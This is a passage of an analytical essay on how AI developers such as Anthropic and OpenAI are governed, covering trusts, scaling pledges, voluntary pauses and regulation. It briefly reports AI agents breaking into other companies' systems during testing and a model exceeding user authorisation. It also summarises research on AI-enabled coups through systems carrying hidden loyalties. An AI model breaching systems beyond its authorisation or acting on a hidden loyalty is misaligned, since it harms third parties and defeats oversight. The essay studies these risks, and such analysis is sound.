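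The Trust is weaker than this makes it sound. It can choose directors who might dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it cannot dismiss him itself. Before the share sale, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can still overrule it. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was empty. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted that Amodei could break a tie on the board, so with three directors on each side the Trust's majority was only nominal.

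The Trust would matter more after the founders left. If the number of founders in their voting group stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and their special share lapses when it ends. Until then, the arrangement depends heavily on what seven people want, as those who hold the control view would stress.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but delayed it, and Brockman expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

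The founders' votes protect Anthropic from its new shareholders, but the company must still keep finding customers to pay its bills. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only about $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. A pause of a few months would therefore hurt its growth more than its chances of survival.

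### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it thinks more capable models require. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

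The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. Some invented figures show how strong the pressure can be. Suppose that two AI companies would each earn $10 billion if neither paused and $8 billion if both did. A company that paused alone would earn $4 billion, and its rival $13 billion. An accident by either would cost each of them $30 billion. The chance of one is 20% if both continue, 10% if one pauses, and 2% if both pause. After subtracting the average cost of accidents, a company can expect, in billions:

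| | Its rival continues | Its rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 4 | 10 |
| It pauses | 1 | 7.4 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a joint pause to a race. So even a company that cared only about profit would support a law that made everyone pause. An AI company's call for such a law is therefore little evidence of its motives.

A company's decision about pausing alone reveals more, because doing so would cost it $3 billion. Suppose an accident would also cost the public $100 billion. Pausing alone would then save the public $10 billion on average, and a company would do it if it valued a dollar of the public's losses at more than 30 cents of its own. By giving up its pledge, Anthropic made it harder for anyone to hold it to pausing alone. The change served its commercial interest, but a company that sincerely believed it was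 the safest developer might have done the same. Such a company would see its own survival as a means to its purpose, and goal displacement can also begin that way.

OpenAI's pauses began after an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". The company paused some training for two weeks.

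In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. It later resumed training with the models cut off from the internet. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

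OpenAI lost nearly two months of sales of an improved model, though it could still sell the earlier Astra. Self-interest explains these decisions about as well as the mission does. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and investigations.

Anthropic also suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, after its models had breached other organisations during testing. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model from November to January, and said that no security incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic would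 also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

This delay is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days, and Mowshowitz had concluded from its filing that the company would not slow down on its own. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January. But in the same essay he asked for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and a reputation for caution may help the company win customers. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay will set progress back by less than six weeks.

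Its cost in money is hard to estimate. Payments of $69.8 billion a year come to about $8 billion over six weeks, but the same computers also serve customers and run other research, so the true cost is probably much smaller. The share price is not much help either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion, compared with $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but AI shares in general had been falling, and the two figures may count shares differently. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion without the shares promised to staff and $1.5 trillion with them.

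Withholding a finished model is even weaker evidence of restraint. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of both companies told the news site Axios that the public might never get some of their newest models. A company that withholds its best model loses sales, but it can still use the model for research and pull ahead of its rivals. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks.

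Employees can also pressure these companies. In July 2026, staff at many AI firms signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in the following months both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. That summer's accidents could explain the slowdown even without the letter. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 because they were ready to leave together and had somewhere to go. A letter in favour of slowing down puts much less pressure on an employer if the signers will keep working whatever the employer decides.

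### Governments in control

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to oversee their most advanced AI through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

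In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for more. He wanted companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. This would address the race in the example because no company would have to stop alone.

It would also give a great deal of power to some officials, who have interests of their own. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over agreements for military use (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A government that can stop a company from releasing AI may also want to decide what the AI does.

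Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in a democracy. They describe three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which the systems would act on once the army relied on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else. The head of an AI company, like a president, might be able to do some of this.

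A conspiracy has always needed many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. Replacing most of them with AI could make exposure much less likely. Suppose a coup requires 100 helpers, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because real helpers influence one another.

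Many safety proposals aim to make AI reliably follow its controllers' instructions, which would also make it easier for those controllers to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give more than one body access to the most capable systems. Sharing access conflicts with a common idea for slowing AI down, which is to put all the most advanced work into a single national project. Such a project would have no domestic rival to race against, but whoever ran it would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

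### Which remedies fit which view

Each of the four views suggests a different way of keeping an AI developer to its purpose.

| View | Remedy it favours | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | Outside auditors with the power to stop work | An institution will not restrain itself | They may depend on the company for information or money |
| Control | Dispersed control, so that major decisions need several bodies' consent | No small group can then use the institution for itself | The same few people may sit on all the bodies |
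| Dependence | Protection for staff who object or resign | The company needs them | Staff may prefer growth, and AI may replace them |
| Group-agent | A charter that binds the company to its purpose | The rules set the goal | Somebody has to enforce it |

A company's charter constrains it only as far as someone can enforce it. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI have a duty to balance purpose against profit, but their directors have about as much discretion as the business judgment rule gives directors of other companies. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so the public it is supposed to benefit cannot. A promise is more likely to last if someone outside the company must agree to change it. Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy by itself, whereas OpenAI made its promise about the safety committee to an attorney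 general who could have opposed its restructuring.

Staff often know about a danger before anyone outside does, but speaking up can cost them money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. The company soon dropped the practice. Legal protection for people who report dangers would help, but it would not determine what staff want. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives employees some special votes that carry no financial return and depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This may favour staff with less to gain from growth, but the same votes can also help the founders overrule the Trust.

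Auditors can find problems that a company would rather not disclose, but having an auditor doesn't guarantee that they will be found. Sunbeam had one throughout its accounting fraud. Independent assessors who work inside an AI company, as Amodei proposes, would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might also come to think like the company's employees. They would need the power to stop a training run, or a regulator who could act on their reports, because otherwise the company could ignore their findings.

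Spreading control of AI among several bodies can work better when each has the power to stop it than when each has the power to use it. Suppose three independent bodies review each new model, any of them can block it, and each fails to notice a dangerous model 20% of the time. Only 0.8% of dangerous models will get past all three. If each also wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, together they will block about 14% of them, and companies would certainly object. For military uses, the same principle would require several bodies to agree before anybody could act, which would make a coup harder.

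The 0.8% figure would not hold if all three bodies relied on the chief executive for information, because they would then share blind spots, as copies of one AI model do. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Toner's account as reported by Fortune (2024).
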